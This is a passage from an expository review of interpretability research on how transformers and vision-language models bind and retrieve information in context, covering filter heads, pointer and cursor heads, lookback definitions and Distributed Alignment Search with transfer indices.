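With a lookback, the model defers work until the question arrives, but a transformer can also learn to do the work early. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small 12-layer model on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among many irrelevant ones, and the model would then have to give the value of z.

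Changing the 8 to another number and patching one token at a time showed where the new number had an effect. The new value moved along the chain, first to the "b" on the right of the second line, then to the "q" on the right of the third, and finally to the question. These steps happened mainly in layers 6 to 10. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses the same representation along the chain.

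The model therefore carries values forward before the question specifies a variable, although each step still involves retrieval. The right-hand token of a line holds the name of that line's variable and its number. Swapping the directions for names had the predicted effect in 87 per cent of cases, and swapping those for numbers did in 92 per cent. The name serves as an address and the number as a payload. But the later token already contains the same name, so the match resembles the lexical mechanism and doesn't require a reference copied twice from one source. For the longest chains, the patches also traced the number only part of the way, so the rest of its path is still unknown.

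The model at first guessed among numbers and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to prefer numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56 per cent, and only later learned to follow the chain, which raised it above 99 per cent. The earlier shortcut never disappeared. When the answer was on the first line, the first layers of the fully trained model still often sent it straight to the final token. Wu and colleagues found this only because they separated the programs by where the answer was, so a test that pooled the programs would have missed it.

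## Filtering lists: a portable query and a rival strategy

Wu and colleagues' model did much of its work before it reached the question, but they had trained it only to follow variables through a program. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that a large language model filtering a list can also do the work before it reaches the question or wait until then, depending on the order of the prompt.

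### The tasks and the heads

A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and then asks for the fruit. The model has to apply the condition "is a fruit" to the items and pick the one that meets it, an operation programmers call a filter.

Sen Sharma and colleagues used six tasks in which the model filters a list and then uses the result in different ways. In three of them, it must name the only, first or last match, respectively. In a fourth, it must give the letter of the match in a multiple-choice list. In the other two, it must count the matches or say whether there are any. Most experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of the main model in the belief-tracking experiments. It picked the only matching object 99 per cent of the time but counted the matches correctly only 67 per cent.

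In the middle layers, some attention heads at the final token attend mostly to the matching item. Attention can be misleading, so the researchers searched for heads whose queries change the answer when replaced. Replacing the query of a single head often had little effect because other heads can compensate, so they trained a mask to select a group of heads whose queries together change the answer, much as Prakash and colleagues had selected directions in the belief stories.

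For the task with a single matching object, the search selected 79 heads, called filter heads, which make up less than 2 per cent of the total. Together, these heads attend to the matching item. This is a useful independent check because the search did not select heads by where they attend.

The model also needs these heads. When the researchers let them read only the opening marker of the text from the final token, accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent on prompts the model had previously answered correctly. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 99.6 per cent. The first-match and last-match tasks, each tested with its own set of heads, fell to 13 and 9 per cent. Multiple choice fell to 0.4 per cent, far below chance, so the intervention may also have damaged something else, such as the ability to answer with a letter. Counting stayed at 90 per cent and checking for a match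 at 99 per cent, so the model must have another way to do those two tasks.

### Moving a query to another list

The main experiment tests what the filter heads' queries contain. In one example, the source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle.

The researchers moved the filter heads' queries from the end of the source prompt to the end of the destination prompt and changed nothing else. The model's new answer depends on what the queries contain.

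| Content of the moved queries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The condition "is a fruit" | peach |
| The position of the cherry, first in its list | binder |
| The cherry itself | probably peach, the most similar item |
| Nothing that affects the choice | scooter |

A trial counted as a success if the item that meets the source condition, here the peach, got the highest score in the destination list. The success rate was 0.863 over 512 pairs of prompts. With 79 ordinary token-copying induction heads, or 79 random heads, it was zero.

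"Peach" alone can't show whether the queries contain the condition or the cherry. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with source prompts that ask for a fruit when the list has none. The success rate was still 0.80, so the queries work even when the source list has no answer to copy.

The queries do contain some information about position, however. When a transfer failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same place as the source answer. The researchers reduced this effect by moving the source answer to different places in its list and averaging the resulting queries, which raised the success rate by 7 to 10 points. The 0.863 figure includes this correction. As with the averaged binding IDs, the result shows that the condition is enough to redirect the model, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses only the condition.

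In another experiment, the researchers moved the "fruit" queries as before and also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one, such as the peach and the watch. If the heads find items by their keys, they should now find the peach's key at "watch" and retrieve the content stored there. The model chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of 552 cases. The heads therefore find an item by its key, which can be separated from the content they retrieve, as in the toy example where two items swap keys.

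The queries can also be combined. Adding a "fruit" query $q_1$ to a "vehicle" query $q_2$ made the model select the one item that met either condition in 65 per cent of cases. This is what one would expect from the way attention computes its scores, since

$$(q_1 + q_2)\cdot k = q_1 \cdot k + q_2 \cdot k,$$

and a key that matches either query well gets a high total.

### Where the transfer works and where it fails

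The next test used the heads from the object task for other kinds of condition. Both prompts in a pair now came from the new task, so, for example, the query for "is an actor" replaced the query for another profession.

| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Profession of a person | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Nationality of a person | 0.504 | 0.305 |
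| Rhyme | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Llama-70B answers at least 99 per cent of the questions about nationality and landmarks correctly, so the moved queries miss part of how it does so. This may be partly because the relevant fact isn't always available at the item. Adding an instruction before the list to recall the people's nationalities raised the success rate from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction for landmarks raised it from 0.576 to 0.670. For rhyme, these heads have almost no effect, even on examples the model gets right. They seem to select by meaning, and selecting by sound probably requires other heads.

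Changes in wording matter much less. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and in Gemma-27B every combination scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Moving them between single-line and bulleted lists gave 0.80 to 0.83. Longer lists were not much harder either, at least up to seven non-matching items, where the rate in Llama-70B was still close to 0.8.

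Transfer between tasks is less consistent. Inserting a "fruit" query into a prompt that asks how many vehicles there are should make the model count the fruit instead. Queries from the tasks that ask for an item or its letter did not have this effect. Queries from the first-match and last-match tasks worked well within their own tasks but transferred poorly to others. The researchers suggest that these queries mix the condition with information about the task. That seems reasonable, since "the first animal" is a different request from "the animal", and a head might store it as one combined request.

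The same researchers found filter heads in two smaller models, with success rates on the object task of 0.856 in Gemma-9B and 0.826 in Llama-8B. But all four models come from two families, and most scores are from a single trial with one set of prompt templates.

### When the question comes first

Llama-70B picked the matching object 99.3 per cent of the time whether the question came before or after the list. But when both prompts put the question first, moving the filter heads' queries from one to the other had almost no effect in Llama-70B and succeeded at a rate of only 0.055 in Gemma-27B.

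Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that when the question comes first, the model uses the early-flag strategy described earlier, marking each matching item as it reads. They compared the two strategies to lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result only when it needs it, and eager evaluation, where it computes the result as soon as it can.

They first tested this by patching the whole residual vectors at the last two tokens, one layer at a time. With the question last, patching middle layers of Llama-70B made the model choose the item that met the source condition in about 70 per cent of cases. With the question first, that item's score rose, but the original answer still scored higher. This is expected if the items already carry flags, because the patch doesn't change the flags.

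To remove the flags, the researchers replaced the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word from a neutral text without a question. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first but stayed at 96 per cent when it came last.

The replacement could also have lowered accuracy by disrupting the model in some general way, though the high score with the question last makes this less likely. A third experiment tests a more specific prediction. Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate the experiment with a list of a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife, and two prompts that ask for the vehicle and the fruit. They patched the final tokens from one prompt into the other and replaced the vectors at every item. The vectors at "monkey" came from a prompt that asked for an animal, so they should carry a flag. The vectors at the other items came from prompts whose questions those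 items did not match, so they should carry none.

The monkey is the wrong answer to both questions. Yet when the question came first and the patch to the final tokens was in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the item with the planted flag. When the question came last, replacing the item vectors made almost no difference. This is strong evidence for the flag. It also shows that the flag means something like "this matches the question" without recording which question, since a flag from a question about animals worked in a prompt about fruit or vehicles.

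The model only partly switches from one strategy to the other. It still answered 46 per cent of the question-first prompts correctly without flags, more than it would by guessing from a list of five or six items. Moving queries between the two kinds of prompt in Gemma-27B also gave intermediate scores.

| Source of the query | Into a prompt with the question last | Into a prompt with the question first |
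|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Prompt with the question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

A query moved from a question-last prompt still overrode the original answer in 41 per cent of question-first prompts, so the filter heads can affect the answer even when flags are present. The score for two question-first prompts is therefore near zero both because the flags compete with the moved query and because that query carries less of the condition than one from a question-last prompt. In Llama-70B, queries from question-first prompts scored somewhat higher, at 0.398, when moved into question-last prompts.

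### A narrow and a broad definition of lookback

Whether a filter head performs a lookback depends on the definition. Prakash and colleagues use a narrow one, in which the pointer and address are copied from one source. Under a broad definition, the model only has to store information as it reads and then, after reading the question, retrieve it by matching a query formed from the question with the keys of earlier tokens.

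When the question comes after the list, filter heads clearly meet the broad definition. The condition is in the query, the key determines which item the heads find, and the selection happens after the model has processed the question.

List filtering doesn't meet the narrow definition of lookback. In the belief stories, "coffee" has an address because Carla put it in a cup, and that address would be lost if the vector for "coffee" came from an unrelated text. In list filtering, the model was still 96 per cent accurate with item vectors from neutral texts, so the items did not need an address from the prompt. The key for "peach" reflects what the model learned about peaches in training, and the query gets its condition from the question. No earlier token supplies both the key's information and the query's condition, so there is no source reference to patch.

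If the concept of fruit counted as the shared source because the model's knowledge of fruit shapes both the query and the key, then any match between related words would count as a lookback. Requiring a common source would then exclude little.

The four researchers, three of whom also worked on the belief-tracking study, treat the lookback as a possible next step after filtering. A filter head might retrieve the ordering ID of the matching item, which a lookback could then use to fetch the item or its letter. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs between multiple-choice prompts that listed the same items in a different order. This raised the scores of both the source prompt's answer and the item that held the same position in the patched prompt. The heads therefore seem to write both the item and its position. The researchers call the result somewhat inconclusive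 because changing an early filter head's output could also alter the condition that later filter heads use.

Under the narrow definition, then, list filtering is evidence against a single mechanism for all in-context retrieval. The lookback claim would apply to tasks in which the prompt itself establishes what belongs together, such as who has which drink. Selection by meaning would be a separate mechanism that might feed into lookback. Under the broad definition, filter heads support the claim, but so do induction heads and the matching of names in long lists, which work without two copies of a reference. The broad claim still excludes some possibilities, such as a model flagging the answer in advance so that it no longer needs to look for what the question describes. The same model relies mainly on such flags when the question comes first, so the broad claim also fails as a general claim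 about filtering.

The narrow definition is more useful for deciding whether two tasks share a mechanism, because it specifies where the matching information must come from. It also suggests an experiment with invented categories. Suppose a prompt defines peaches and trucks as "daxes", lists a watch, a peach and a knife, and ends with the question of which one is a dax. The answer can't come from training. The model could copy a code for "dax" from the definition to both the listed peach and the question, which would be a narrow lookback, or it could retrieve at the question which things are daxes and search the list for those. Patching the definition, once with the vectors at the listed items held fixed and once with them free to change, would distinguish the two. Ablating the filter heads would then show whether the model needs them for this task too.

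## Pointers into images: the same steps in vision-language models

A filter head finds "peach" using what the model has learned about peaches. An object in an image also has a position, which a model could use as an address. In a vision-language model (VLM), a separate network, the vision encoder, first turns patches of the image into vectors. A language model, called the backbone, then processes these vectors like text tokens, using the same attention heads. In the experiments below, the image comes before the question, so the question can't affect the vectors of the image tokens.

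### Places as addresses

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found signs of two steps in Qwen2-VL-7B when it had to complete a caption that described all but one of the coloured shapes in an image. At the final token, the middle layers encoded the missing object's position, and later layers encoded its colour and shape. Patching individual attention heads revealed one group, mostly in layers 18 to 21, that computes the position, and another, mostly in layers 21 to 27, that uses it to retrieve the colour and shape.

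To test whether the image keys contain addresses, they used images with four objects and averaged the difference between the keys at two places, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done for whole vectors. Adding this difference at one object and subtracting it at the other should swap the objects' addresses but not their colours. When asked for the colour of one object, the model should then give the colour of the other. In layers 21 to 28, this swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective, depending on the pair of places. It was far less effective when applied across all layers, possibly because it also disturbed earlier steps.

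Assouel and colleagues also changed the model's answers by swapping place codes in the image values in layers 5 to 15, where words in the text seem to pick up the place of the object they name. Swapping the values should change the pointer, and swapping the keys should change the address. If both come from one source, swapping both at once should restore the original answer. That experiment would be equivalent to letting the drink words change in the belief stories.

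### Five letters for five possibilities

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced the steps in more detail, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model sees a strip of four panels, each with a shape and a letter inside it, and has to name the letter inside a given shape. A pair of inputs could look like this:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
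| Original, question about the star | star, T | heart, P | circle, K | square, R |
| Counterfactual, question about the heart | circle, A | square, B | heart, D | star, E |

The correct answers are T and D. When a state from the counterfactual run is patched into the original run, the model's answer depends on what that state contains.

| What the patch moves | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | T |
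| The counterfactual answer itself | D |
| The place of that answer, panel 3 | K |
| The request for a heart | P |
| The layout of the counterfactual strip | R |

In the last case, the model still looks for the star but finds it in panel 4, where it appears in the counterfactual strip. It then reads the letter in panel 4 of the original strip. The researchers kept only pairs in which all five letters differ and the model answers both questions correctly.

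They also used different pairs to choose the heads and to test them. They patched each of the model's 1,152 heads on its own in 200 discovery pairs and ranked the heads by how much each raised the score of the predicted letter. On 100 validation pairs, they chose the smallest group of heads that produced this letter in at least 80 per cent of cases, or the best group if none did. All the main results come from 500 held-out pairs, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

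### Finding, carrying and following the pointer

Patching the whole vector at the final token, the colon after "Answer", gave the same sequence as in the belief stories. With patches up to layer 20, the model still answered T. With patches in layers 23 to 29, it mostly answered K, so the colon held a pointer to a panel in those layers. From layer 30, it answered D.

The pointer appeared earlier at the word for the shape, around layer 20. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that VLMs attach location codes to the words for objects. Gandikota and colleagues found three groups of heads that account for the pointer's path.

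| Heads | Token | Patched state | Answer K | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads, layers 15–21 | shape word | outputs | 85.9% | at most 0.1% |
| 16 relay heads, mostly layers 19–23 | colon | values | 87.5% | at most 0.1% |
| 32 gaze heads, layers 19–34 | colon | queries | 74.0% | 0.0% |

The binding heads identify the panel that contains the requested shape and form a pointer to it. The relay heads move this pointer to the colon, and the gaze heads use it to read the letter from the image.

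Further tests linked the three steps. The researchers changed only the binding heads' outputs in one run, then let the relay heads of an otherwise unchanged run read the resulting values. The model answered K in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the changed binding outputs but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model answered T in 98.4 per cent of cases, so the pointer acts through the gaze heads.

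Ablation showed that even on this simple task, the model can either follow a pointer at the end or carry the answer forward. When the relay heads could not attend from the colon to the text, only 7.8 per cent of answers remained correct, compared with 99.8 per cent when random heads were blocked instead. But when the gaze heads could not attend to the image, 88.2 per cent remained correct, because tokens between the shape word and the colon also read the letter and pass it on. With both routes blocked, only 2.6 per cent remained correct.

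### Changing the query and the keys separately

To see how the model finds the right panel, Gandikota and colleagues patched the queries and the image keys at the shape word separately.

Patching in the queries of eight heads from the counterfactual run made the model search for a heart in the original strip, and it answered P in 81.0 per cent of cases. Patching in the image keys of eight heads made it search for a star in the counterfactual layout, and it answered R in 83.1 per cent. Patching both, which involved ten heads in all, made it search for a heart in the counterfactual layout, which leads to panel 3, and it answered K in 95.0 per cent.

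These are the most direct tests of whether retrieval depends on a match between queries and keys, because they change the queries and keys separately, and each change should produce a different letter. If the heads received the panel's place in some other way, changing the queries would not produce P, and changing the keys would not produce R. The combined patch tests whether the queries and keys work together. Unlike the experiments on swapped boxes, these patches use complete queries and keys from real runs, so they don't depend on averaging to isolate a code.

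The query patch was the least clean of the three. It produced K instead of P in 8.1 per cent of cases, because the pointer forms while these heads are running and some of their queries already contain part of it. When the researchers ranked heads by how much they moved the request but not the pointer, they needed 128 heads to pass their threshold. Those heads produced P in 94.5 per cent of cases and never produced K.

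These heads, though, match a query from the word "star" itself, after the first MLP has processed it, with a key from the star in the image. The first step therefore resembles a filter head more than a narrow lookback, which requires the same reference to be copied to two tokens.

The later steps fit the lookback better. When the binding heads read the image values of the counterfactual strip, 95.4 per cent of answers stayed the same, as expected if those values supply the panel's place, which is the same in both strips, and not its letter. The gaze heads then seem to match this place with the image keys, because giving them the counterfactual keys left 93.2 per cent of answers unchanged. An unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, but Assouel and colleagues' key swap supports the same conclusion in a related model.

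The pointer is thus a copy of information about a panel, and the address stays at that panel, so only one copy has to move, as in the reflexive mechanism. Whether this counts as a narrow lookback depends on how strictly one reads the requirement for two copies.

### Where the places come from

The backbone has to work out which item came first in a text, but with an image it may receive this information ready-made. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, using images of three objects in a row or column and questions about an object's position relative to another.

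The researchers swapped the position information of the left and right objects while keeping the colours the same. Replacing only the object tokens did not reliably change the answer. Replacing them together with the strips of background around the objects did, even when the researchers changed only the vectors that the vision encoder had passed to the backbone. The encoder therefore supplies the position information and spreads it across the image, whereas information about order in text is usually held in one token or a few adjacent ones.

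The backbone can also form its own code for order, without the encoder's place information. Cui and colleagues removed that information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Patching only the objects' tokens now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B, so the backbone had formed such a code. They found similar results in five models from three families.

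To test whether the encoder's code also matters in photographs, they strengthened it across the whole image while the models answered questions about where objects were. This corrected 40 per cent of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 per cent when they strengthened random directions instead. They chose the strength separately for each question, which makes all these figures somewhat optimistic, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other examples.

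The second route matters more for the claim of a single mechanism. A text-only model has no vision encoder, so it has no counterpart to the main source of addresses in images. The backbone's own code for images might be the one it uses for text, but showing that would require moving the code between the two. Gandikota and colleagues did not change anything in the vision encoder, so we can't tell from their patches which source supplies the places that their binding heads copy.

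### Keeping track of a list

The same heads also help the model when a question has several answers. In the list task of Gandikota and colleagues, the strip has six panels and the question asks for the letter inside each heart. After every answer, the model has to find the next heart without repeating itself. To do this, it has to work out its progress again from the letters already written. It can't pass a running record from answer to answer, because each update would have to happen in a later layer than the one before, and the model would soon run out of layers.

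The researchers tested three forms this record could take. In the counterfactual run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The researchers copied the vector at that run's last comma to the colon of another run, in which the model had written nothing and the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Form of the record | Next answer comes from |
|---|---|
| A count: two letters written | panel 3 |
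| A set: panels 2 and 4 done | panel 1 |
| A position: done up to panel 4 | panel 6 |

Patching layers 13 to 18 mostly gave the answer expected from a count, but patching layer 20 made the model answer from panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases. By that layer, the comma contains what the researchers call a cursor, the position the model has reached in the list.

The binding heads set this cursor by linking the last written letter to its panel. In one test, the hearts were in panels 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the model had written the letters from panels 1 and 3. At the second letter, the researchers gave the binding heads the keys from an image in which that letter was in panel 4. The model then skipped panel 4 and answered from panel 6 in 84.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0 per cent when random heads were changed instead. The model marks the panel as done rather than the letter. When the next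 heart contained the same letter, the model wrote it again in 95.8 per cent of lists.

A lookback alone doesn't explain how the model chooses the next panel. The model has to move from the last panel to the nearest match it hasn't written yet, and three searches failed to find a small group of heads that does this. The choice seems to be spread over layers 20 to 25, after which the gaze heads read the chosen panel.

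Errors on longer strips fit this account. With ten panels and seven matches, the model wrote 75.8 per cent of lists without a mistake, and its most common error was to skip a match. When it did, the binding heads always attended most to the panel of the last written letter, but the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4 per cent of cases. The error therefore arose between these two steps, when the model chose the next panel.

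### How much the heads are shared

Gandikota and colleagues tested the same heads on other kinds of question without searching for new heads. When the question named a colour ("the red circle") or an object ("next to the cat"), the binding heads moved the pointer in 96.9 per cent of cases, more often than for shapes. The relay and gaze heads also worked in over 90 per cent of cases, so none of the three types depends on the question naming a shape.

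The last step is more specialised, as the model seems to use the same heads to find a place but partly different ones to read what is there. In all those tests the answer was a letter. When the model had to name a coloured shape instead, patching the outputs of the 32 gaze heads changed the shape it named in 82.0 per cent of cases. For small drawn objects, patching the same heads changed the object named in only 9.8 per cent. A new search found 32 heads for which patching changed the object in 86.1 per cent of cases, and 14 of them were among the original gaze heads. With three-letter words, the original heads retrieved little more than the first letter.

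The researchers also looked for the mechanism in models of four sizes, with a separate search for heads in each.

| Test in Qwen3-VL | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads' outputs move the pointer | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Gaze heads' queries redirect reading | 63.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Comma contains the cursor, best layer | 22% | 53% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Binding heads at the last letter move the cursor | 10.5% | 23.5% | 84.2% | 23.0% |

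Binding and reading appear at every size, but the clean cursor appears only in the two larger models, and only the 8B model strongly reuses the binding heads. In the 32B model, a new search found 64 heads that moved the cursor in 68.0 per cent of lists. Nine of them were binding heads, and the other 55 had no effect without those nine. The 32B model therefore shows some reuse too, but the figure of 84.2 per cent applies only to the 8B model.

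Five models from other developers gave mixed results. In three of them, a single vector at the colon carried a clear pointer. Three could do the list task, and all of those had a cursor. These tests patched whole vectors or blocked attention but did not search for individual heads, so they support the claim that the models use a similar algorithm, but not that they use similar heads.

Gandikota and Bau (2026) had earlier found gaze heads by another method. In *Gaze Heads*, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of six-panel comic strips and ranked its heads by how much attention they gave to the panel in question. Forcing the top 100 heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe that panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Doing the same with random heads did not redirect the answer. Similar heads appeared in several other models, but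 not in some model families whose vision encoder was frozen during training.

Of the 32 gaze heads in the later study, 23 were in this earlier top 100, compared with about three expected by chance. The overlap is informative because the two studies used different images and chose heads in different ways. But the earlier ranking contains few of the binding or relay heads. A search based only on attention to the right panel would have found the heads for the last step and missed most of those for the steps before it.

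### Lists without an image

To test whether the list mechanism needs an image, Gandikota and colleagues described the six panels to Qwen3-VL-8B in words, such as "Panel 1: a star with the letter G". The model listed the letters correctly 89 per cent of the time. When the comma could not attend to the last written letter, the model repeated that letter 72 per cent of the time. The researchers searched again and found 16 heads that moved the cursor in 61 per cent of held-out cases. Seven of them were binding heads from the image task, which is direct evidence that one model uses some of the same heads for images and text.

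It isn't evidence about text-only models, because Qwen3-VL had already learned from images. The natural comparison would be Qwen3, the text-only model its backbone started as, but Qwen3-8B listed the letters correctly in only 32 per cent of cases with this prompt. The researchers therefore leave open whether the mechanism existed before the training on images. For spatial questions, *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) notes that earlier work on text-only models has mainly tested whether they can infer positions and relations, and less often how they do it.

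The image experiments also don't connect these heads to the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B, a different model doing a different task. A closer test would give Qwen3-VL-8B the belief stories or the texts about boxes and patch the binding, relay and gaze heads found on the strips. If patching them moved the pointer there too, the same test on a text-only Qwen model, with a prompt it can handle, would show whether the shared heads depend on training with images.

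## Are the internal codes interchangeable between tasks?

Even if a model uses the same attention heads for two tasks, the information those heads read may be encoded differently in each. Researchers can test for a shared code by learning a subspace that controls the answer in one task and checking whether the same subspace controls the answer in the other.

Swapping codes between tasks is a harder test than searching for them in each task separately, because both searches can succeed even if the codes have nothing in common. Feng and Steinhardt moved binding IDs between simple pairing tasks, but they estimated those codes by averaging. More recent experiments use learned directions instead.

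### Distributed Alignment Search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced the usual method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). A model may spread one variable over many numbers, so a test that replaces individual numbers can fail even when the hypothesis is right.

The paper illustrates this with a small network that should output "true" only if both its inputs are true. The network outputs "true" when the sum of its two internal units exceeds 1.8. The units are 0.60 and 1.28 when both inputs are true, and −0.34 and 0.94 when only the second is true. To test whether the first unit represents the first input, a researcher might replace the −0.34 in the second case with the 0.60 from the first. If the hypothesis were right, the network would now output "true", but the sum is only 1.54, so it outputs "false".

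But the network does represent the first input separately, using both units together. The units' values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the units become 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is "true".

Nobody can work out the right rotation of a language model's activations by hand, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a token, a layer and a number of directions, and start with random directions perpendicular to each other.
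2. Build pairs of prompts and use the hypothesis to work out what the model should answer after the swap.
3. Run both prompts. In the original run, replace the part of the vector that lies along the chosen directions with the same part from the counterfactual run.
4. Let the model finish and measure how far its output is from the predicted answer.
5. Adjust the directions to reduce this error, without changing the model's own weights, and repeat from step 3.
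6. Test the final directions on new pairs.

Step 3 is the same subspace swap that Prakash and colleagues used on the belief stories, with the projection matrix $P = R R^{\top}$, where the columns of $R$ are the directions. They selected directions from a fixed list, whereas DAS can rotate its directions freely. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many directions are needed.

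A search this flexible can find directions that do not play that role in the model's normal computation, which is another reason to test them on a task that the search did not use.

A successful swap also doesn't show what information the directions contain. In a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search within that subspace showed that it mostly held the identities of the two words.

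### Measuring transfer

The raw share of answers that change is a poor measure of transfer, because even a random subspace changes some of them. The scale on which Steele and colleagues scored transfer corrects for this. They call it a transfer index:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{\text{cross-task rate} - \text{random floor}}{\text{within-task rate} - \text{random floor}}.$$

For example, suppose that directions learned on hypotheticals change 100 per cent of answers about hypotheticals and 83 per cent of answers about beliefs, while random directions change 37 per cent. The index is

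$$\frac{0.83 - 0.37}{1.00 - 0.37} = \frac{0.46}{0.63} \approx 0.73.$$

Researchers can choose which rate counts as full transfer. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compares transferred directions with directions learned on the destination task. If those learned directions reached only 90 per cent in the example, the index would be 0.87 instead of 0.73. This comparison is fairer when one task is harder to control than the other.

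A random subspace is also a rather weak baseline. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used stricter controls. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" appears earlier in the sentence, as it does in "It was the boy that the man liked". In Pythia, a family of open models, they learned a direction for this pattern on some constructions and applied it to others. They also applied it to two unrelated control tasks, one with a similar distance between the relevant words and one with the same possible continuations. Transfer to new constructions was significantly stronger than to either control. The second control matters most, because a direction that merely made certain continuations more likely would have transferred to that task too.

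### Paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals

Steele and colleagues tested transfer between contexts in which an object's colour can differ from its real colour. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality, then that it is green in a painting, and ends with "Consider the cup." The two colours come from a set of four, and the order of the first two sentences varies at random. Other prompts replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility or something a person said.

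A linear classifier could read both colours from the vector at the final "cup" in Qwen2.5-3B, with 96 per cent accuracy for the real colour and 94 per cent for the painted one. The model therefore has both colours available, and something must determine which one it outputs.

The researchers used DAS to learn eight directions that switch the model's answer from the real colour to the alternative in one kind of context. They then applied these directions unchanged to other kinds. The experiment used five of the nine kinds of context. They had set the threshold for a shared mechanism in advance, at an index of 0.7. In the kind of context where they were learned, the directions changed every answer in all three models.

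| Model | Transfer index | Range over three runs | Share of answers changed in other kinds of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 | 0.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 | 0.79–0.84 |

All three averages pass the 0.7 threshold, but only Pythia passes it in every run. The researchers set the threshold beforehand, so they could not choose one that suited the results, though 0.7 is still an arbitrary cutoff. The indices are more consistent with a code that is largely shared across contexts than with one that is identical across them.

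Four directions transferred almost as well as eight. Directions learned on the past also worked on the future, which was not used in training. They changed 81 to 90 per cent of answers there, compared with 27 to 33 per cent for random directions. Directions learned on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models.

The researchers had first built a direction by hand, as the average difference between vectors for the alternative context and for reality. In Qwen, swapping along this direction changed 58.3 per cent of answers, the same as for a random direction. Swapping along one learned direction changed 88.3 per cent, two changed 96.7 per cent and four changed all of them. Adding the hand-built direction to the vector instead changed 48 per cent, within the range of 16 to 58 per cent for twenty random directions.

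So an experiment with averages alone would have missed the shared code. Comparing the hand-built direction with just one random direction could also easily have been misleading, because the random directions varied so much. It is unclear why a single random direction changed more answers here than eight did in the transfer experiments.

### What the shared directions might contain

Transfer between these prompts could occur even without a shared code for contexts. The possible answers are the same four colours in every kind of context, so directions that control which colour the model is about to output might work in all of them.

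In Qwen, the final token may already have held the answer when it was patched, because Steele and colleagues patched layer 34 of 36 and found the heads that write the colours to the output in layers 31 to 33. The paper describes the patch as at or before the output stage in each model, which doesn't fit its layer numbers for Qwen. Falcon3 is a better test because the patch was in layer 13, before the heads that write the colours in layers 19 to 21. Falcon3 also had the lowest index.

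A control with paintings addresses part of the problem by taking the replacement state from a prompt with a different painted colour. The patched model mostly gave the painted colour from its own prompt, and gave the colour from the other prompt in at most 13 per cent of cases. So for paintings, the directions mainly select a context and don't just carry a colour. Running the same control on other transfers, such as from hypotheticals to beliefs, would make those results much stronger.

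Because each prompt contains only one alternative to reality, the directions may instead mean "the other colour, not the real one". Such directions would transfer between all the contexts even if the model also had separate codes for paintings and beliefs. The belief stories with two characters had the same weakness.

A further experiment suggests that the number of alternatives matters. Steele and colleagues gave larger Qwen and OLMo-2 models prompts about what someone used to believe and what they believe now. Directions learned for one belief had no effect on the other. Neither context is reality, so a single switch between reality and everything else can't distinguish them.

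A prompt with a real, a painted and a believed colour would distinguish these explanations. If the shared directions identify the context, a replacement from a painting prompt should select the painted colour, and a replacement from a belief prompt should select the believed colour. If the directions only mean "not real", the replacement should not reliably select either of those colours.

### Codes that match after a rotation

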